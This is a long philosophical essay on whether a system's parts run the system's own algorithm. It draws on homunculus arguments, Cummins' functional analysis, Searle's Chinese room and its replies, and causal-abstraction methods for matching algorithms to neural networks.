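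The claim that no part of a network runs the network's algorithm depends on how the network is divided, because another division might put everything relevant inside a single part. This limits what the argument can establish. But whichever division we choose, we can't infer a part's algorithm from the system's without knowing what happens inside the part.

### When a part does run the same algorithm

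Block remarks that one could build an adder whose gates were whole computers, or even people. A part like that could run the system's own algorithm. Suppose we replace one AND gate in the multiplier with a clerk. An AND gate in effect multiplies its two inputs, because 1 × 1 is 1 and the other products are 0, so the clerk can do the gate's job by working out each product with repeated addition. For 1 × 1, the clerk starts at 0, adds 1 once and outputs 1. For 1 × 0, the clerk adds nothing and outputs 0.

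The machine now multiplies by repeated addition, and so does the clerk acting as one of its gates. But if we send the clerk home and put the ordinary gate back, the registers will go through the same values. The machine runs the same algorithm either way, so we couldn't have inferred the clerk's algorithm from it. The clerk multiplies this way because of their own training and working memory.

We can try the same replacement in other systems whose parts seem to share the algorithm of the whole.

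**Redundant copies.** Some systems that must not fail have three computers do the same calculation and then take a majority vote. The system as a whole collects three answers and outputs the majority, which none of the three computers does. Suppose all three multiply by repeated addition. If one of them looked up 3 × 4 in a multiplication table instead, it would still output 12, and the vote would be the same. Engineers sometimes give the computers different programs on purpose, so that a single mistake in a program doesn't affect all three. If we also describe the system as multiplying by repeated addition, we are relying on what we already know about the copies.

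**Networks in which every node runs the same program.** Four computers connected in a ring hold the numbers 3, 9, 4 and 1. In each round, every computer sends its number to its two neighbours, then keeps the largest of its own number and the two it has received. After one round, they hold 9, 9, 9 and 4. After two rounds, they all hold 9, so the network has found the largest number.

Every computer runs the same program, which compares three numbers, but the network's algorithm passes the largest number around a ring. If we disconnect the computer that starts with 1, it can run its program forever without receiving the 9. If we instead give one computer a new program that sorts the three numbers and keeps the last, the network still spreads the 9 in two rounds. If we know that the computers are identical, we can learn about the others by examining one, but none of them is a small version of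 the network.

The giant cells in the Game of Life are an exception only because their designers built them to be. Each cell in an ordinary block follows the rules, but the block as a whole does not behave like one giant cell.

A recursive algorithm includes itself as a step. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half by merge sort, and merges the results. Given 3 4 2 1, it sorts 3 4 and 2 1 separately to get 3 4 and 1 2. It then repeatedly takes the smaller of the two items at the front of these lists, which gives 1 2 3 4. If a manager gave each half of the list to a different clerk, and each clerk used merge sort on their half, the clerks would be running the same algorithm as the office.

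The inference from system to part is more plausible for merge sort, because its definition requires smaller merge sorts. But the definition doesn't require separate parts to carry them out. On an ordinary computer, one processor can sort the left half and then the right half, so the smaller sorts are stages of the process, not parts of the machine. To conclude that a particular clerk runs merge sort, we would also need to know that this clerk sorts a whole half.

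Even that might not be enough. If we treat "sort this half" as a single step, a clerk could use insertion sort without changing the office's algorithm. Practical sorting programs often switch to insertion sort for short lists. The repetition also has to stop when a clerk receives a list of one item, because there is nothing to split or merge, and the clerk hands the list back.

A system's algorithm does depend on a part's algorithm when that part does the whole computation. Suppose a modern cash register has a single chip that does all the adding, and the chip adds by carrying. If we replace it with a chip that counts up one unit at a time, the register no longer adds by carrying.

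We can infer the chip's algorithm from the register's only if we already know that every step happens in the chip. A register that adds by carrying might instead have a chip that only adds single digits and a separate wheel that holds the carry. Once we know that every step happens in the chip, we have already matched the algorithm to the chip's own circuits, so we don't need to infer it from the register.

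The same reasoning applies to parts that nobody would normally pick out, such as everything in the register except the drawer. This part adds by carrying because it contains everything that performs the steps. But an ordinary gate inside the chip does not add by carrying, even though the chip does.

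## Can a part of a mind be said to do what the whole mind does?

Suppose someone explains seeing by saying that the eye forms an image, nerves carry the image to a screen inside the brain, and something in the brain looks at the screen. We still need to explain how this inner viewer sees. If it has an eye and a screen of its own, another viewer must look at that screen, and so on without end. Philosophers call such a viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

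The regress shows that we can't explain how a person sees by positing a part that sees, but it doesn't rule out such a part. For example, a system might consist of three computers that each multiply 3 by 4 and then vote on the answer. The system multiplies because its computers do, but saying so explains almost nothing about how multiplication works.

A similar regress arises for algorithms. If running an algorithm always meant reading instructions and obeying them, a machine would need a part that could read. Reading is complicated and presumably follows a procedure, so that part would need another part to read the instructions for reading. The regress stops because some operations need no instructions. An AND gate responds to its inputs because of how an engineer built it, without reading any instructions.

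### Little men with less and less to do

*The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor, 1968) starts with an account of how we tie our shoes that looks like the worst kind of regress. In this account, a little man lives in your head and keeps a library. When you want to tie your shoes, he takes down a book of instructions. When he reads the instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand, he presses a button, and wheels, cogs and hydraulic mechanisms make your left hand seize the lace. When he gets to the word "end", he puts the book back.

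Reading a manual is harder than tying a shoe, so this can't be a complete explanation, and Fodor doesn't claim that it is. The little man stands in for faculties that psychologists haven't yet described, and giving him a job makes it obvious what they still have to explain. Fodor also imagines him delegating to a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who directs workers that search the input for traces of a shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand. The foreman supervises grasping much as the little man supervises tying, so the same kind of activity occurs at two levels of parts. But the foreman's job is smaller than the little man's, and the workers don't supervise anyone.

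Daniel Dennett made this into a general strategy in *Brainstorms* (1978). In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he describes it as replacing the little man with a committee. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers. Each of these then becomes a committee of less clever members. The process ends with members whose only task is something like picking the larger of two numbers. A simple machine can do that without intelligence, so no further little man is needed to explain how it is done.

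Suppose a small committee has to decide which is larger, 52 or 47. A reader supplies the tens digits, a comparer picks the larger of two digits, and an overseer asks for the units digits only if the tens digits are equal. Here the comparer picks 5 over 4, so the committee answers 52. The comparer does compare numbers, but only single digits, and doesn't run the committee's whole procedure, which includes the overseer's rule about when to check the units.

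Stich and Nichols name Dennett and William Lycan among the many philosophers who developed the approach in Fodor's paper. In *Consciousness* (1987), Lycan objected to drawing a single line between the jobs that a mind's parts do and the physical stuff that does them. A psychologist may treat a nerve cell as hardware, but a cell biologist can divide its work among smaller parts with jobs of their own. On Lycan's view, the little men get gradually simpler at every level down.

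Dennett later came to think that the committee was too orderly, and that neurons compete with one another more than they follow orders from above. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) suggest that this revision may even call into question how researchers now practise cognitive neuroscience. The regress need not return, because competing neurons can be just as unintelligent as obedient ones. But if the revision is right, we have less reason to expect every member of the committee to have a counterpart in the brain.

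### When does a division explain anything?

It is easy to invent inner agents to explain what a mind does. We could say that people recognise faces because one inner clerk studies the eyes, another studies the nose and a supervisor announces the name, without knowing whether this is true or how a clerk studies a nose. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) sets out what a good division into parts has to achieve, and credits Fodor with grasping the idea in psychology.

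Some capacities can be explained without breaking them down into simpler ones. For example, an object less dense than water rises when you let go of it under water. By Archimedes' principle, the upward push on the object exceeds its weight, and the general laws of motion explain why it then rises. An assembly line needs a different kind of explanation. It can produce a car because its workers and machines can do simpler tasks and do them in a certain order. Cummins calls this organisation a program, meaning that someone could write it down as a flow chart.

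For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to such an explanation. Part *x* of a system *s* has the function of doing φ, relative to an analysis of how *s* is able to do ψ, if and only if

- *x* is able to do φ in *s*, and
- the analysis adequately explains how *s* is able to do ψ, partly by appealing to *x*'s ability to do φ.

If ψ is building a car, φ might be fitting a door. A worker who fits doors may also whistle, but whistling isn't a function relative to this analysis.

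The definition doesn't require φ and ψ to differ, so it allows a part to do what the whole does, but Cummins thinks we learn little from such cases. For example, every part of a mammal's circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds make up the noise of the whole system. The heart can beat at various rates, which explains why the noise varies in tempo. This is presumably all true, but it explains the system's noise only by the noises of its parts. Cummins suggests that an analysis becomes more interesting as the parts' capacities become simpler than the whole's and more different from it in kind, and as the organisation linking the parts becomes more complex. Block's multiplier does well on all three counts, while the three voting computers do badly on the first two.

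These criteria help explain why the parts in a good explanation of a mind rarely do what the whole mind does. Researchers who want to explain understanding look for parts that don't understand. This is a preference about explanations, so a brain could still contain a part that shares a capacity with the whole. A researcher who found one would then have to explain how that part has the capacity.

Cummins also limits what we can infer about parts from the capacities of a whole. Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel had tried to explain why hearts are present by the fact that they circulate blood. But an artificial pump can circulate blood too, so we can deduce at most that something is circulating it. Even a part that does the job may not be necessary, since someone whose right kidney works can manage without the left one.

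Cummins allows a weaker inference. Our best explanation of photosynthesis involves chlorophyll, so we can reasonably infer that a plant that photosynthesises contains it. Similarly, someone who knows that all cash registers of a certain make have a carry wheel can infer that a particular one does, but only because somebody has opened the others.

We can also divide a capacity into steps without dividing the thing that has it into parts. Cummins mentions someone who knows nothing about cooking but bakes a cake by following a recipe. The whole person does every step, including the stirring and pouring. So a psychologist who correctly divides mental arithmetic into steps hasn't yet shown that a separate part of the brain performs each one.

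### Do brains believe things?

Even a committee of simple clerks has members who "remember" and "evaluate". In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to this way of talking, however simple the clerks are. They accuse many neuroscientists of a *mereological fallacy*, which is describing the brain in terms that make sense only for a whole animal. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.)

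Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Bennett and Hacker hold that we apply words such as "sees" and "believes" on the basis of what living creatures say and do. Someone who believes that it is raining might take an umbrella, or look surprised to find the street dry. A brain does neither, so on their view "her brain believes that it is raining" is meaningless rather than false, at least until someone gives it a new meaning. They accept that some words apply to both wholes and parts. For example, a man can be sunburnt, and so can his face. Margaret Boden made a similar point in 1988, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. She regarded the brain as the causal basis of intelligence, but held that it is the person who is intelligent.

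Dennett and John Searle replied in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007), which contains both sides of the debate. Dennett agreed that it is a mistake to ascribe full-blown belief to a part of the brain. But he thought a part could have something less than that, just as a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor without knowing much about doctors. Searle thought Bennett and Hacker had confused the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. Groaning is one way we tell that someone is in pain, but the pain itself is a conscious experience, which Searle locates in the brain.

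Copeland reports in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that Searle has also said he sees nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English. Searle compares understanding to digestion, which we ascribe both to people and to their stomachs. That comparison works because we already know which organs digest food. We couldn't infer from "she digests pizza" that her teeth digest pizza.

Carrie Figdor goes further than Dennett. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she argues that some psychological verbs, such as "decides" and "prefers", can apply to neurons literally. Part of her case is that scientists extend the same mathematical models from people to much simpler things. In one such model, evidence for two options builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of them. Psychologists developed it for human choices, and researchers later applied it to fruit flies. If such a model captures what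 deciding is, scientists have to find out what else decides, and we can't rule out neurons in advance.

Figdor's view comes closest of these to a claim about algorithms, because it rests on models of a process. But two systems can fit the same equation and still follow different steps. Even if a person and a neuron did decide in the same way, scientists would have to study both to find out. Her argument removes an objection to saying that a part does what the whole does, but it doesn't let us infer how one works from how the other works.

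Bennett and Hacker's charge depends on how we apply words such as "believes". We apply "runs an algorithm" by a different test, which is whether the system's states match the steps and cause one another in the right way. A chip can pass this test without behaving like a living creature, and so could part of a brain. Their objection does affect loose descriptions of the steps. If a programmer says that the multiplier's controller "decides" whether to continue, we can describe the same algorithm by saying that it starts another round unless N is 0. If we can't restate a step this way, as might happen with "understand the question", the algorithm isn't yet definite enough to match to anything.

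### The man in the Chinese room

The best-known argument from part to whole is about a man who knows no Chinese. Searle made it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in response to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's programs could also give answers of this kind.

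Searle imagines himself in a locked room with a large amount of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He can tell the characters apart only by their shapes, and the rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to the ones that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions, and they treat what he hands back as answers. He gets so good at this that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of them mean. Searle concludes that a computer running the program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

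According to the systems reply, as Searle calls it, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and the system may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle finds it hard to believe that adding bits of paper to a man could produce understanding, and complains that his critics simply assume it does.

Copeland's objection doesn't require that assumption. He asks only whether Searle's conclusion follows, and compares the argument to inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner never has. He agrees that Schank's program didn't understand stories. Damper's *The Chinese Room Argument* criticises a similar comparison, about an organisation with taxable assets in Japan, in Copeland's 2002 chapter *The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View*. Damper says that the law creates organisations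 that can own assets in place of individuals, and that nothing like this is true of the room. He is right, but Copeland needs the comparison only to show that an argument of this form can have a true premise and a false conclusion. Searle then has to explain why understanding is different.

The inference from one man to the system clearly fails when it concerns the algorithm rather than understanding. The Stanford entry describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day, they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Together they ran a translation program that no student ran alone. Mickevich's main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. Searle would agree. He too accepts that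 the program runs, but he denies that running it is enough for understanding.

### The man who memorises the rules

Searle's main answer to the systems reply is to put the whole system inside the man. The man memorises the rules and the characters and does all the calculations in his head, so he can leave the room and work outdoors. Searle says that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, and that the system therefore doesn't either, because it is now just a part of him.

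This reverses the direction of the argument. In the room, the man was a part and the system was the whole. Outdoors, the man is the whole and the system is a part. Copeland sets out the premises that this version needs, roughly as follows:

1. The man cannot understand Chinese.
2. The system is part of the man.
3. If a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it.
4. So the system cannot understand Chinese.

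The conclusion follows from these premises, but Copeland points out that Searle never argues for premise 3, and he offers a counterexample to it. In it, researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in a branch of logic. The man watches the proofs appear on a screen and can't make sense of them, so part of him can prove theorems that he can't prove himself. Copeland's 2002 chapter has another example, in which modules in our brains solve tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls.

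Damper finds the kidnapping story wildly implausible, but Copeland only needs it to be possible. Premise 3 covers every person and every ability, so one possible exception is enough to refute it. For algorithms, we don't need an imaginary case, because the adder inside Block's multiplier adds by carrying, whereas the machine as a whole multiplies by repeated addition.

Searle could reply that the kidnapped man *can* prove the theorems, because part of him can. But then we would have to ignore the man when he says he can't. Copeland notes that we would also have to ignore the man who memorised the rules when he says he doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle's argument depends on believing him.

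We could also save premise 3 by restricting it to words such as "understands". Bennett and Hacker could accept this, since they think that no part of a person understands anything. But then no part of a native Chinese speaker understands Chinese either, so the conclusion would be true of everyone and we would learn nothing from it about programs. Searle can't accept the restriction if he is willing to say that his brain understands English.

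Searle also compares the parts of the man. The part that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. According to the Stanford entry, David Cole and Ned Block reply that the result might be more like two people in one head. If so, the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese wouldn't show that the Chinese speaker doesn't understand it. Searle would say that this assumes what his critics have to prove. But we can't settle this by asking the man in English, because the English speaker would answer.

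Damper raises a doubt about premise 1. As a child, Damper learned multiplication tables by rote, and felt that understanding came gradually through using them to solve problems. Searle's case is different, because the man in it doesn't know he is answering questions. Still, it seems less clear than Searle suggests that someone could memorise all those rules and understand nothing.

According to the Stanford entry, Shaffer's *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009) agrees with Searle that familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but defends a weaker version in which understanding *could* emerge from manipulating symbols in complex ways. This possibility is enough to block a proof that no program can understand, but it isn't evidence that any program does.

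Another of Searle's objections to the systems reply is that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, we would have to say that a stomach understands, because we can also describe a stomach as processing information. This is close to Putnam's worry that a rock runs every program of a simple kind. A defender of the systems reply can answer that a stomach may run some program, but its states don't match the steps of a program for answering questions in Chinese.

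A defender of the systems reply can also believe that whether a whole system understands depends on its algorithm, and not only on its outputs. Block, an early supporter of the systems reply, describes an imaginary machine that stores a sensible response to anything a judge could type in an hour's conversation. It would be too large to build, but it would converse as well as a person. Block says it would have the intelligence of a jukebox, because its programmers thought of every response in advance.

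Searle later applied his argument to connectionist networks, in which simple units excite and inhibit one another. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English doing the work of the units. Copeland suggests that they could pass one another green tokens for excitation and red tokens for inhibition. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle infers that the group doesn't either. Copeland replies that this is another inference from part to whole, and that Searle then needs a further inference from the group to the network it simulates. Searle often warns that a simulation can lack properties of the original. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't get anyone wet. If so, the group might not understand Chinese even if the network it simulates does.

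Cole reverses the thought experiment. Suppose that each neuron in Cole's brain is conscious, and notices itself firing and squirting chemicals at its neighbours. None of them understands English, and they would find it implausible that together they could produce an understanding of English. They would be wrong, because Cole does understand English.

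## How can an algorithm be matched to the parts of a neural network?

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial neural network and change any of them while the network runs. This puts them in a better position than Cole's conscious neurons, which might not work out what they were doing together even if they shared what they knew. But researchers need to define "match" before they can use their recordings and changes to support one algorithm over another. The best-developed definition uses *causal abstraction*. Roughly, an algorithm matches a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

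*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers this as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm. Its main example is a task that Premack introduced in 1983. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Two circles are therefore like two stars, and a circle and a square are like a star and a moon, but two circles are not like a star and a moon. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons haven't shown that they can. Some researchers have argued that it requires manipulating symbols, and that neural networks couldn't learn it in a way that extends to new objects.

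### Algorithms as causal models

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value, usually from the values of other variables. If we write the objects as 0s and 1s, the obvious algorithm for Premack's task has seven variables. A1 to A4 hold the four objects, and the other three follow these rules:

- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are the same, and 0 if they differ.
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are the same, and 0 if they differ.
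- C is 1 if B1 and B2 are the same, and 0 if they differ.

C is the answer, where 1 means "alike". For the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0.

An *intervention* replaces the rule that determines a variable's value. The simplest intervention sets the variable to a fixed value. If we hold B1 at 0 and keep the same input, B1 and B2 are both 0, so C becomes 1.

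We can treat the network as a causal model too, with a variable for each unit. Comparing it with the algorithm then takes two translations. One, written τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. If *L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm, *H* is an *exact transformation* of *L* when

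τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω translates. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. Both routes have to end in the same state. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the equation covers ordinary runs as well as experiments.

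*L* and *H* are two descriptions of the same whole, so the equation concerns levels of realization and doesn't mention parts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise points out that agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. *Constructive abstraction* specifies this by assigning each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, with no unit in two groups, and a rule for reading the variable's value from the group's activity. Some units may belong to no group.

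### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues apply the definition to a small hand-made network, simplified from one in *Causal Abstraction*. It has four inputs, two rows of four hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative.

In the first row, unit 1 subtracts the second object from the first, and unit 2 subtracts the first from the second.

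| First pair | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | The objects are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | the same |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | different |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | different |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | the same |

Unit 1 is active only for the input 1, 0. When it is inactive, the objects could be the same or different, so unit 1 doesn't compute sameness by itself, and neither does unit 2. Together, the two units represent sameness because their outputs are equal when the objects match and unequal when they don't. Units 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair.

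Let *p* be the total output of units 1 and 2, and *q* the total output of units 3 and 4. Each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair. In the second row, units 5 and 6 compute *p* − *q* and *q* − *p*, and units 7 and 8 pass on *p* and *q*. The output unit multiplies the outputs of units 7 and 8 by a further weight and adds them to the outputs of units 5 and 6. An output of 0 means "alike".

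Geiger and colleagues print that further weight as +0.99, but the arithmetic works only if it is negative.

| First pair | Second pair | Output with +0.99 | Output with −0.99 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | Alike |
| Same | Different | 1.99 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Different | Same | 1.99 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Different | Different | 1.98 | 0 | Alike |

With +0.99, the network gets the last row wrong. With −0.99, the sum in the last row is −1.98, which the output unit turns into 0. (For inputs of 0 and 1, any weight above −1 and up to 0 would give the right answers, so units 7 and 8 aren't strictly needed.)

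B1 in the algorithm corresponds to units 1 and 2 in the network, B2 to units 3 and 4, and C to the output unit. To read B1, we check whether units 1 and 2 have equal outputs. *Causal Abstraction* breaks every match of this kind into three operations. Here, we ignore units 5 to 8, merge units 1 and 2 into a single variable, and merge that variable's values (0, 1) and (1, 0), since both count as "different".

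We can test the match with an interchange intervention. We run the network on the base input 0, 0, 1, 0, but set units 1 and 2 to the activity they would have for an input that begins 1, 0.

| | Units 1, 2 | Units 3, 4 | Units 5, 6, 7, 8 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| With the exchange | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Alike |

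The algorithm gives the same result. B1 becomes 0 if it takes the value it would have for an input that begins 1, 0. B2 is also 0, so C is 1.

Exchanging unit 1 alone would fail this test. Suppose the other input begins 0, 1 instead. These two objects differ, so the algorithm still predicts that the answer will change to "alike". But unit 1 is inactive for both 0, 1 and 0, 0, so exchanging its activity changes nothing.

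Exchanging one unit can also put the group into a state that no input produces. If the base input begins 0, 1 and we take only unit 1 from an input that begins 1, 0, then units 1 and 2 are both 1. Because their outputs are equal, our rule for reading B1 would give "same", but *p* is now 2 and the rest of the network treats the pair as different. The definition lets the reading rule leave some states without a translation, so we can leave out (1, 1), but then the match doesn't cover what happens in that state.

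The whole network compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results, but no single unit runs this algorithm. Unit 1 does a subtraction that depends only on the first pair. The output unit only adds up four weighted numbers to produce the answer.

### A step that no component performs

The definition so far requires each step of the algorithm to have its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues relax this requirement by allowing a *translation*, which replaces the system's variables with new ones that carry exactly the same information. In their full definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system.

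This circuit has the same four inputs, A1 to A4, and two intermediate components. D1 compares the first pair and outputs 1 if the objects are the same. D2 computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. The output unit copies D2 and ignores D1. D2 doesn't have to compare any pairs, because two pairs of 0s and 1s are alike (both contain matching objects, or neither does) exactly when the total number of 1s is even. For example, 0, 0, 1, 0 contains one 1, so D2 outputs 0. No component computes whether the objects in the second pair are the same.

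We can still recover the original algorithm by redescribing the circuit. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 if they aren't. For the input 0, 0, 1, 0, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0, which is correct because the second pair differs. This works for every input because D1 shows whether the first pair matches and D2 shows whether the two pairs are alike (both match or both differ), which together determine whether the second pair matches.

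The redescription loses no information, because we can recover D1 and D2 from B1 and B2. D1 is B1, and D2 is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. So we can work out which changes to the circuit correspond to setting B1 or B2. *Causal Abstraction* gives a general rule. We let the original components compute their values, translate these into the new variables, overwrite the one we want to set, and translate the result back into values for the original components.

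| To set | D1 has to be | D2 has to be |
|---|---|---|
| B1 to 1 | 1 | 1 if A3 and A4 are the same, otherwise 0 |
| B1 to 0 | 0 | 0 if A3 and A4 are the same, otherwise 1 |
| B2 to 1 | as before | 1 if A1 and A2 are the same, otherwise 0 |
| B2 to 0 | as before | 0 if A1 and A2 are the same, otherwise 1 |

For example, to set B1 to 0 for the input 0, 0, 1, 0, we make D1 output 0 and D2 output 1, because A3 and A4 differ. The answer changes to "alike", as it does in the algorithm and the small network. The equation for exact transformations holds for all such changes.

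But these are strange interventions. In the small network, we could set B1 by giving two units activity they sometimes have anyway. Here, we have to rebuild D2 so that it compares A3 with A4 instead of counting all the 1s. If we only set D1 to 0, the answer doesn't change, because no other component uses D1.

This makes it hard to say where the circuit represents sameness. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a part to represent something in a task: the part carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent it. D1 carries information about the first pair, but the circuit doesn't use it. Geiger and colleagues conclude that if the circuit represents the sameness of a pair at all, something like an operation on the circuit must represent it, rather than a component or its activity.

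Many people would deny that this circuit runs the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues understand why, but they are inclined to count it as an implementation, though one that may not explain much. On their account, a claim about which algorithm a system runs can be correct even if the algorithm has a step that no component performs.

### Looking for steps in a rotated space

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the hand-made one. Exchanging the activity of particular neurons only makes sense if a step is located in those neurons. But *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that networks often spread information over many neurons in overlapping patterns. We may then need a translation to find steps that the network uses.

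*Causal Abstraction* gives the simple example of a network that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units together hold the two inputs, but rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mix of both.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

The output unit undoes the turn and adds the two inputs by calculating 1.28 × unit 1 + 0.60 × unit 2. It outputs 1 if the total is 2.

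Suppose the base input is 0, 1, and we want to replace its first input with the one from 1, 0. Both inputs should then count as 1, so the output should be 1. If we exchange unit 1, the hidden units hold 0.94 and 0.94, which gives a total of about 1.77. If we exchange unit 2, they hold 0.34 and −0.34, which gives a total of about 0.23. The output is 0 in both cases, so neither unit holds the first input by itself. Exchanging both units would replace the second input too. We can replace only the first input if we turn the axes back by 20 degrees, exchange the first coordinate and turn the axes forward again. The units then hold 1.28 and 0.60, and the output is 1.

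In a real network, nobody knows in advance how far to turn the axes, and there may be hundreds or thousands of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* to find the rotation automatically. It works like this:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, and chooses a step, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that might hold the step.
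2. The computer runs the network on a base input and another input, and rotates the layer's activity in both runs.
3. It exchanges the chosen coordinates, rotates the activity back and lets the base run continue.
4. It compares the network's output with what the algorithm would output after the corresponding exchange.
5. It adjusts the rotation slightly to make the two agree more often, and repeats the process with many pairs of inputs. The network itself doesn't change.
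6. The researcher tests the final rotation on pairs of inputs that the search didn't use.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of exchanges after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network, although more than one algorithm or circuit may fit the same network. Researchers originally had to find the right number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) included this number in the automatic search and applied the method to Alpaca, an early chatbot model.

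Premack's task was one of the first tests of this matching. Networks can learn to judge pairs of objects they haven't seen before, contrary to what some psychologists expected. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work could not match the algorithm to any groups of single neurons in such a network, but could match it after rotating the activity of a layer. So the network had a part that represented "these two are the same", if a direction in the layer's activity counts as a part.

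A good match for a step can still be misleading about what the network represents. The 2023 paper also studied whether a network could tell that one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". The search found activity that perfectly matched a variable recording the answer, but that activity could be split into pieces that recorded which words were present. In the other experiment, the activity that carried "same" could not be split into pieces for each object. The paper treats this as evidence that the network represented the relation itself.

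Most scores are below 100%, and an imperfect match can be described in more than one way. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. We could say that it runs the obvious algorithm with an error, or that it perfectly runs a slightly different algorithm with an exception for that pair. The second description fits the definition better. Geiger and colleagues see reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm, which may be a better guide to other behaviour and lets us say that the network has misrepresented something. But if we prefer a less accurate match because it explains more, we are no longer relying on the match alone.

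### Can any network be made to match any algorithm?

Because strange translations are possible, the worry about Putnam's rock returns. Searle made a similar argument in 1992, and Geiger and colleagues trace the idea to Ian Hinckfuss, before Putnam. Causal abstraction includes versions of both requirements from Chalmers's reply, one about other circumstances and one about separate parts. But the requirement about separate parts rules out much less if we can redescribe the system before dividing it into parts.

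Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, if there are no limits on how we redescribe each layer, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as the possible sentences of English do.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
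- For every layer and every possible output, there is some activity in that layer that would produce the output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to make room for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof concerns interventions that use values the network or algorithm could reach through some input or chain of exchanges. Roughly, it works because each layer's activity identifies the input, so a complicated enough redescription can compute the value that any step of any algorithm would have. The layer can also produce every output, so the redescription can turn each exchange into whatever activity produces the answer the algorithm requires. The redescription then performs the computation that we attribute to the network.

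Not every network meets the conditions. The small hand-made network fails the second one, because its first row has the same activity for 0, 0 as for 1, 1. Its hidden units don't preserve what the first object was, so no redescription could find an algorithm in them that starts by copying that object. But Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting the conditions. For instance, they prove that transformers almost certainly meet the second one before training, if we ignore rounding.

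They also tested how easy such matches are to find. In one experiment, they trained small networks on Premack's task, with each object represented by four numbers, and searched for three algorithms using three kinds of redescription: single neurons, rotations and a *non-linear* map. The non-linear map, a neural network trained for the purpose, can bend and stretch the space of activity as well as turn it. With rotations, the comparison of pairs was much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier layers. With the non-linear map, it could be found almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher who used rotations would therefore have drawn a conclusion about where the network compares the pairs that the results from the non-linear map don't support.

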